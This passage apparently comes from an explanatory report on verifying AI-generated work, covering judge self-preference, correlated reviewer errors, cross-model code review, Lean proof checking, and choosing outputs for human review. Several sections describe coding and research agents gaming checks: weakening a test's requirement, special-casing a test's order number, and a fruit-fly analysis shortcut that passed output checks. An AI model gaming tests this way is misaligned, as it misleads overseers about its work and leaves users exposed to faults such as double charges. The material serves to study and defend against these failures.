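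Roytburg and colleagues tested older models, mostly on questions with a right answer, whereas Ansari and colleagues tested recent ones on open-ended medical advice. It seems likely that many early estimates were much too high, but that some current judges still favour their own work substantially when quality is partly a matter of opinion. Because judges differ so much, an average from either study is a poor guide to how a particular model will rate its own work.

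### Familiar text or recognised authorship

Researchers have proposed two main causes for the preference that remains. One is familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges tend to rate text with low perplexity more highly than human evaluators do. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, and a model usually predicts its own writing well. The other is self-recognition, in which the judge detects that it wrote the text and favours it for that reason.

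Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested these explanations on a task that involved no writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every selection drew on the same sentences, no model could favour its own wording.

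When the judges didn't know which model had made each selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

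In the next experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, while its true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the scores they had given without labels, six of them scored selections higher when labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's.

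Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with full-length research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so it didn't simply make the judges more generous. They consider the results closer to the self-recognition account than to the familiarity account. Each model's selections did follow a recognisable pattern, which let a simple classifier identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. They argue that if familiarity were enough, judges should have favoured their own selections without any label.

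That argument may not extend to ordinary text. A selection of someone else's sentences probably isn't as familiar to a model as its own prose. The label results also show only that a judge responds when told it is the author, not that it can recognize its own work without being told.

The medical study gives some reason to think that recognition is not the main cause when judges work blind. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the judges had favoured their own answers because they recognised them, naming the models should have made recognition easier and widened the gap. Shared style, formatting or ideas of what makes a good answer are more likely explanations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the label experiment, because a model may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself,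 whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

### Hiding authorship and other remedies

The label experiment suggests that it helps to avoid telling a judge that it wrote the work. A developer can easily remove this information from a prompt that asks the coding agent to "review your change." But the medical judges showed most of their self-preference even when they saw no names, so hiding authorship addresses only part of the problem.

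Paraphrasing the work before the review could also remove stylistic cues. Mahbub and Feng studied this on a reading-comprehension test, but when Roytburg and colleagues added their control to the same setup, two of the three judges showed no self-preference. An intervention can therefore appear to reduce a bias, or fail to reduce it, when the bias was never there. In code, paraphrasing may also change information the reviewer needs, for example by rewording a comment or renaming a variable.

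Written criteria can reduce a model's preference for its own work, but they don't eliminate it. Ansari and colleagues found an average gap of 1.22 places when judges had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and a gap of 1.26 without any criteria on a sample of 100 questions. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked outputs against criteria than when they compared two outputs directly. On medical conversations, however, judges still favoured themselves, more on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and more on criteria that described faults than on criteria that described good qualities. GPT-5 rated its own performance on these conversations about 4 points higher than a group of judges did.

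Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. Having judges reason more is less reliable. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on the instruction-following tasks.

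Combining judges from several model families also helps. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. A vote dilutes any one model's preference for its own work because the other four judges don't share its reason for favouring that work, but they may still share its mistakes.

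### When two evaluators miss the same fault

The earlier calculation, in which a second evaluator caught 16 of the 20 faulty outputs that the first had missed, assumed that the two made independent errors. Let a be the probability that the first evaluator misses a fault, b the probability that the second does, and r the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

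The first term is the probability that both evaluators miss a fault if their misses are independent. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two outcomes, each a miss or a catch. Multiplying it by r gives the additional probability of a joint miss due to the correlation. If each evaluator misses 20% of faults, the formula simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss, per 100 | Caught by the second, of the 20 the first missed |
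|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.39 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If two evaluators each catch 80% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 40% of the faults that the first missed. A developer deciding whether to add another review needs that 40% figure. Testing each evaluator separately can't reveal it, because both would score 80% whatever the correlation.

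The formula applies to any evaluator, and the problem it describes is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, written by students at two universities from the same specification.

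Every version ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on a few inputs as many as eight failed at once. The programmers had worked separately but had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. Voting still helped with faults that only one version had, but the system as a whole was less reliable than it would have been if failures were independent.

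### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. But two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right on a random 90% of questions, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. A measure of how similar their errors are should count only the agreement beyond that.

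Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed such a measure, called CAPA. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means they make more similar mistakes. Unlike an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

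The researchers had nine judges mark answers from a range of models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

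Goel and colleagues use the term affinity bias for a judge's tendency to favour models similar to itself, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce a similar result. If a judge would itself give a particular false answer, it will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it, and similar models will give it more often. Either way, a closely related judge is likely to be too generous. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

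*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation directly. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, the value in the second row of the table above.

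Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the estimate is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

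The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points because the weaker judges outvoted it. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the correlation was similar on a different reasoning task, and changing the prompts made little difference.

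A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared 84 of the most confident errors by one such model, Jev, with the answers of three language models from different companies. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

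Some of the human labels may be wrong here too. When several people had rated an item that Jev confidently got wrong, they had often disagreed about it. But even if the labels are wrong, the models' agreement with each other does not independently confirm their answers, because they may all be applying the same convention, which some of the raters did not use.

### Requiring every judge to agree

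A team worried about faulty work getting through can require AI judges to approve it unanimously instead of by majority. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this on database queries. Six open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop, such as finding products with above-average sales. The researchers checked each query by running it on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query. The same six models then judged the queries, alone and in every possible jury, and a jury accepted a query only if all its members did.

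Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Requiring every judge to accept predictably has this effect. If five independent judges each accept 95% of correct work and 50% of faulty work, all five will accept 77% of the correct work and only 3% of the faulty work. If the judges share errors, they will accept more than 3% of the faulty work, because a fault that one judge misses is more likely to be missed by the others, while each additional judge can still reject good work.

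The choice of judges mattered as much as their number. Juries that included the two strongest models, both from OpenAI, were often among the best of their size, and juries with weaker members tended to rank lower. CodeLlama 34B could not distinguish its own correct queries from its wrong ones, whereas the strongest models appeared to judge their own queries well. But these models wrote very few wrong queries, so there was little evidence of how often they would accept one. The experiment also used a single database design and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current coding agents.

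Requiring every judge to accept the work makes sense when a wrong rejection only sends it to a person but a wrong acceptance does real damage, as with the checkout page. Work that they all accept can still be wrong, and the more the judges' errors overlap, the less their agreement adds to one judge's verdict.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Developers often have one company's model review code from another's to avoid shared errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the latter run in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems published after its training data ended, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a final program, which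 could be the draft unchanged. Hidden tests decided whether the program was correct.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
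| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's reviews improved Codex's drafts considerably, but Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, so using a reviewer from a different model family isn't enough by itself to improve a draft. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, and Xiang and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of the reviewer's role from that difference in ability.

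In these cases, having a different model review the drafts added little to the improvement. Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failing drafts when it reviewed them again, and Claude fixed 26 of the same drafts. On Claude's ten failing drafts, each model fixed three. Ten drafts are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that Codex could find errors that Claude couldn't.

On Claude's drafts, the reviewers differed mainly in how many working programs they broke. Codex broke 13, in one case by replacing a correct method for finding a median with one that failed. From the cases they read, the researchers thought Codex tended to rewrite a draft when uncertain, while Claude tended to make small repairs, but they did not measure this. The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because every reviewer had to produce a program and none had to decide first whether a change was necessary.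 A reviewer that only reports faults, like the second copy in the checkout example, can't break the code directly, although a false alarm may lead the developer or the agent to break it.

A draft by Codex with a review by Claude cost about 44 cents per problem, while Claude working alone cost 23 cents and did slightly better. Newer models have since succeeded both, and the test covered short, self-contained programs rather than changes to a large codebase. A team could repeat the comparison with its own models and work, counting both the faults each reviewer fixes and the working code it breaks.

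### What a second model family adds

A reviewer from another model family isn't judging its own work, which removes the most direct form of self-preference. It may still favour work that resembles its own, as Goel and colleagues' judges did. It also makes some different errors, and the formula for joint misses can show whether that makes it a better choice than a related model. Suppose the first evaluator misses 20% of faults, and the team can add either a strong model from the same family, which misses 10%, or a weaker one from another family, which misses 30%. If the first evaluator's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the related model's and 0.2 with the unrelated model's, both evaluators miss 8% of faults with the related model and about 10% with the unrelated one. The related model is the better choice despite the higher correlation. If the unrelated model also missed only 10%, the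 joint misses would fall to about 4%.

These correlations are invented, and a team would have to estimate the real ones for its own work. It can do this by giving both evaluators the same set of known faults and counting how many both miss. As with hit rates, the set needs to include subtle faults.

Disagreement between model families is often more useful than agreement, because reviewers that agree may both be right or may both have made the same mistake. Adding more reviewers with similar training helps little. If one reviewer reports that a customer could pay twice and the other finds nothing wrong, the developer has a specific claim to investigate. Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement between judges also helped identify the criteria on which self-preference was greatest.

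A reviewer from a different model family also cannot supply a fact that both models lack. If nothing in the code or the instructions shows how the payment provider handles repeated requests, both reviewers may assume that it ignores them. Sending the same request twice to the provider's test system would show whether it does.

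## Tests and formal proofs

Software tests and formal proofs are both checked by running a program, so no model's opinion affects the result. For example, a developer can send the same payment request twice to a payment provider's test system and see whether one charge appears or two. Someone still has to choose what to run and decide whether the result answers the question that matters.

### What a passed test shows

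A test for the checkout page might create an order, submit the payment, simulate the loss of the provider's reply, submit the payment again, and check that there was exactly one charge. A pass shows that the code charged once in that situation.

Tests often replace the real payment provider with a stand-in, called a mock, because real charges are slow and cost money. Whoever writes the mock decides how it behaves. If the coding agent assumes that the provider ignores repeated requests, it will probably write a mock that ignores them too. The test then passes even if the code sends the request twice, but the real provider may charge the customer twice.

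Tests written before the agent started work don't contain its assumptions. But if one of them had covered the double charge, the bug would probably never have reached customers. A fix therefore usually needs a new test, which the agent often writes itself. A simple precaution is to run that test on the old code, where it should fail. With the faulty mock, it would pass on both the old code and the new, so the developer would learn, without reading the mock, that the test can't detect the bug.

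An agent can also pass a good test without fixing anything. It might relax "exactly one charge" to "at least one charge", or make the code recognise the test's order number and skip the second request. The developer can find the relaxed requirement by comparing the old and new test files, but the special case is visible only in the code. Forbidding all changes to tests would go too far, because some tests are out of date. If the shop now lets customers split a payment across two cards, a test that requires a single charge is wrong.

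Chen and colleagues caught some of their research agents cheating, though agents fixing ordinary code may cheat at a quite different rate. A hidden test, like the benchmark Chen's team held back, is a good defence because an agent can't fit its work to a test it has never seen. The defence weakens if the agent learns after each attempt whether it passed, since it can then keep whatever happens to work.

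Hidden tests drawn at random from real use would also let the developer estimate the failure rate. If a share p of checkouts go wrong, the chance that n random ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is about 5%, and it is lower when p is higher. A developer who saw 3,000 passes in a row could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one checkout in a thousand goes wrong. A shop with 100,000 orders a month might still have nearly 100 faulty ones.

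### How the Lean kernel checks a proof

A proof can cover every input at once. For example, proving that the sum of two even numbers is always even doesn't require trying pairs of numbers. Any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are integers, so their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. Proofs about programs work in the same general way. In the talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the creator of the Lean programming language described an AI system that translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The translation passed its test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

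Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing and checking formal proofs. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method. Lean then turns it into a fully detailed version, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems.

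Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the proof, just as someone who trusts one of Blum and Kannan's checkers doesn't have to trust the program. This matters more now that AI systems write formal proofs far longer than anyone could read. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI generated 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

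A Lean file can still mislead a reader if its author leaves gaps with the placeholder "sorry" or declares a convenient claim to be an axiom. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or be designed to trick the user.

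| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the theorem | Invalid steps and gaps in this proof | Gaps in other results that it uses |
| List every axiom used | Gaps and added assumptions anywhere in the chain | Code that bypasses the kernel |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems added without a check | Tampered files, or code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
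| Compare with a trusted statement, in isolation and with a second kernel | Deliberately deceptive proofs | A wrong statement, or a bug that affects every kernel used |

For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and a tool called Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the person must also control or trust everything the file imports, because the imported definitions determine what the statement means.

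### A bug in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the disproof was invalid because Lean's kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a falsehood. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

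The disproof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because that version had an unrelated bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design. Proof checkers can therefore share errors too, but people can find and fix a faulty line of code much more easily than a false belief shared by two language models.

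Computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that independent checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that nanoda's developer had already fixed one of them. People had found very few such bugs before 2026, so the lack of past successes is only weak evidence against using a second kernel.

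Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a falsehood, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so trust in con-leche still depends partly on the official kernel. A bug in the compiler could also affect con-leche, so the developers made a version in another programming language, Rust.

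*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used Joachim Breitner's con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. With several current kernels available, an error in the formal statement of a theorem is probably a greater risk than a faulty kernel.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

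Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n of at least 6, a formal version might require primes p and q such that p + q = n. Requiring p + q − n = 0 looks equivalent but isn't, because Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives. Subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

Let p and q both be 3. If n is 6, then 6 − 6 = 0, as it should. If n is 20, then 6 − 20 is also 0, so 3 and 3 satisfy the condition even though they don't add up to 20. The same pair works for every larger even number, so this version of "Goldbach" is easy to prove, and the proof is valid.

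*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used this kind of truncated arithmetic to build a deliberately misleading theorem. The theorem passed all six kernel checks, but the pair (3, 3) gave the right sum for only one of 999,998 even numbers. More kernels would not have helped, because the theorem does follow from its definitions. A reader who tried n = 20 by hand would have found the problem.

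Trying to prove a formal statement can expose some mistakes in it. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem rules out positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A formal version that allows any natural numbers also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but any attempt to prove it should fail.

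A mistake that makes a statement too strong tends to prevent the proof. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous when an AI system is searching for anything the kernel will accept, because they are easier to prove.

A proof can even be evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions behind the statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases, and considered the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was correct. Unlike in the Goldbach example, an error in one of those definitions would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

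### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a step that relied on a wrong sign, so a complete formal proof should have exposed the error before publication.

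About 45% of the papers included some Lean code, but that code didn't always prove the paper's main result. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, an impressive but narrower result.

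OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they considered normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

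Before relying on the Lean code, a person had to check that its theorem matched the one in the paper, that the code compiled, that it used only accepted axioms, and that an independent kernel accepted the proof. Computers can do all of these checks except comparing the theorems. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the theorems matched for the release. A month later, the Xena Project reported that people still had not done all the checks for many of the papers, although its author had no reason to expect failures.

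Checking that formal statements match the informal ones can take much less work than reading the proofs. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader had twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. But the release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so the only recorded review came from AI agents. Other statements need far more reading. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

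Even running the kernel can be difficult for an outsider. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory. The check went ahead on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent, so it depended on the company whose work was being checked.

People can also overstate what their own valid proofs establish. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind claims on that site. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Similarly, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026, the Lean proof established one counterexample, which is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one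 sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the accompanying manuscripts also claim that infinitely many such examples exist.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can repair a faulty step or use another argument, and the kernel will accept any valid proof of the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's formal and written proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, do not correspond. Even if the formal theorem is true, a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument can't rely on the Lean check to show that it is sound.

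### Work without a full specification

A specification can leave out something essential even when a program's purpose is unusually clear, as it is for compression. If the specification requires only that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, then a program that leaves every file unchanged can be proved correct. Requiring every compressed file to be smaller doesn't work either, because no program can shrink every possible file and still recover them all. The specification has to define which files should shrink and by how much, or require the program to follow a particular published method.

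The checkout page is harder to specify. "No order is charged more than once" holds even if the shop never charges anyone. "Every completed order is charged exactly once" is better, but if two quick clicks create two orders, the code can charge each order once and the customer still pays twice. To rule that out, the developer has to define when two clicks belong to the same purchase, even though some customers do want to buy the same thing twice. The kernel can't supply that definition, because it depends on how the shop should work.

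Any proof about the page also needs an assumption about the payment provider. If the formal model of the provider ignores repeated requests but the real provider doesn't, customers still pay twice even though the theorem is valid. Tests against the real system therefore remain useful. Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs for the Axon compiler, and its developers also used tests and audits. John Levine called the idea that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive" when he posted the abstract of the developers' paper, *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), to a newsgroup.

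A program can check the length of a news article's summary and whether every quotation in it appears in the article. A full specification of a fair summary would also have to list which facts a reader needs, which omissions would mislead, and how much weight each side of a dispute deserves. Anyone writing that list would have to read the article closely, and could then probably judge the summary directly.

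## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

When no test or proof can settle whether a change is right, a person has to read it. The developer of the checkout page can't read forty changes carefully in a day, so the team has to decide which ones a person reviews and when.

The team could require approval for every step the agent takes, although people who get constant prompts tend to approve them without looking. It could require approval only where a mistake would be serious, as in payment code. It could review a random sample of changes, as Dodge and Romig's inspectors did with pieces from a lot. It could review the work after the agent finishes. Or it could set limits in advance, such as giving the agent access to the payment provider's test system but not to real cards.

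Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is watching, but only against dangers that someone foresaw. Reviewing the work after the agent has finished gives reviewers more time, but by then the agent may have done harm, such as charging a customer twice. Requiring approval for risky changes depends on knowing which changes are dangerous, while reviewing a random sample doesn't. Most teams will probably need to combine these methods.

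### Fruit flies and the limits of checking results

Fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in 2026 shows how much some of these options require of people. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between steering before a run, monitoring during it, and auditing after it.

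In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed how the agent had reached them, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

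This was a silent defect, a fault in work that looks complete and passes the checks provided. To find it, the auditors needed a record of the procedure as well as the result, and they needed to know that the laboratory averages fly by fly. Such records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, with a log of 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

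Someone monitoring a run live has the same volume of material and less time, so they need cues they can take in quickly. The project's lead researcher showed one for a task in which the agent labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show one line rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

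The same plot may not reveal a smaller error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them may shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

Steering includes limiting the agent, such as by restricting which files it may open, and guiding it, such as by revising its plan or breaking the task into smaller steps. An instruction to calculate each fly's average first might have prevented the shortcut, but someone would have had to anticipate the shortcut. The fieldwork covers a few cases in one laboratory, so it shows how such faults escape notice but not how often.

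### Random selection compared with a risk classifier

Suppose a team produces 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. People have time to read 200 and catch 60% of the faults they see. If the team picks the 200 at random, the sample will include about 10 faulty changes, and people will catch about 6. If a risk classifier picks 200 that include 70% of the faulty changes, people will see 35 and catch about 21.

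| How the team chooses | Faulty changes read | Caught | Read but missed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| 200 by risk classifier | 35 | 21 | 14 | 15 |
| All 1,000, with equal care | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

The classifier more than triples the number of faults caught for the same amount of reading. But 15 faulty changes never reach a person, and more careful reading can't catch those. The team would catch 28 faults if it raised the readers' hit rate from 60% to 80%, or 27 if it raised the classifier's from 70% to 90%, so either improvement would help about equally.

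The faults that a classifier fails to send to a reviewer are likely to be in changes that look harmless. For example, a change to a general setting for how often a shop's software retries failed requests could cause a customer to pay twice, even though the file never mentions payments. If the classifier is a language model with the same assumption as the coding agent, that the payment provider ignores repeated requests, it may rate the change as safe for the same reason the agent did.

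The team can estimate how many faults the classifier misses by having people read a random sample of the changes it passed over. In the example, 15 of the remaining 800 are faulty, or about 1.9%. If people read 50 of them, they will see about one faulty change and may well overlook it, so one sample is too small for a reliable estimate. After 20 batches of this size, they will have read 1,000 changes and caught about 11 faults. The team can then estimate the classifier's miss rate if it has a good estimate of how often its readers overlook a fault.

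### Escalating when a judge is unsure

A team can also let a model judge decide the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest to a person or a stronger evaluator. The difficulty is choosing how confident the judge must be. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets this threshold using cases that people have already labelled. Its judges pick the better of two answers, and the aim is to agree with the majority of human annotators.

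1. Estimate the judge's confidence. The software prompts the judge several times, typically five, each time with a few example verdicts from a different annotator. It averages the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.
2. Calibrate the threshold. The software starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled cases that reach it. From this count it calculates a cautious upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. It lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the rate the user will tolerate, then keeps the last threshold that passed.
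3. Judge new cases. If the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, the software accepts the verdict.
4. Escalate the others. A case below the threshold goes to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If the last judge is also unsure, the procedure returns no verdict.

All the judges in the paper are models, but a team could send the cases left at the end to people.

The upper bound in the calibration step allows for luck. If the judge disagrees with people on k of the n labelled cases above a threshold, the bound is the largest disagreement rate R for which

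P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases at that rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the user will tolerate 10% disagreement and sets δ at 10%. At a threshold of 0.90, 200 labelled cases qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 0.85, 260 cases qualify and the judge disagrees on 20. That is only 7.7%, but the bound is about 10.3%, so the software keeps 0.90.

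The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the judge will agree with people on at least the target share (here 90%) of the cases it accepts. This requires the labelled cases and the new ones to come from the same population. If the coding agent gets a new model or the team starts on an unfamiliar kind of software, someone has to label new cases and calibrate again. The method also assumes that disagreement generally becomes more common as the judge's confidence falls.

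Jung and colleagues guarantee that the judge agrees with people, not that it is right. If the annotators overlooked the double charge, a judge that also overlooks it counts as agreeing with them. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the disagreements could all be about payments.

Average agreement is especially misleading when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, a judge that approves every change agrees with perfect reviewers 95% of the time, so it meets a 90% target without catching any faults. A team using this method for code would do better to limit the share of faulty changes among those the judge approves, and that limit would have to be well below 5%.

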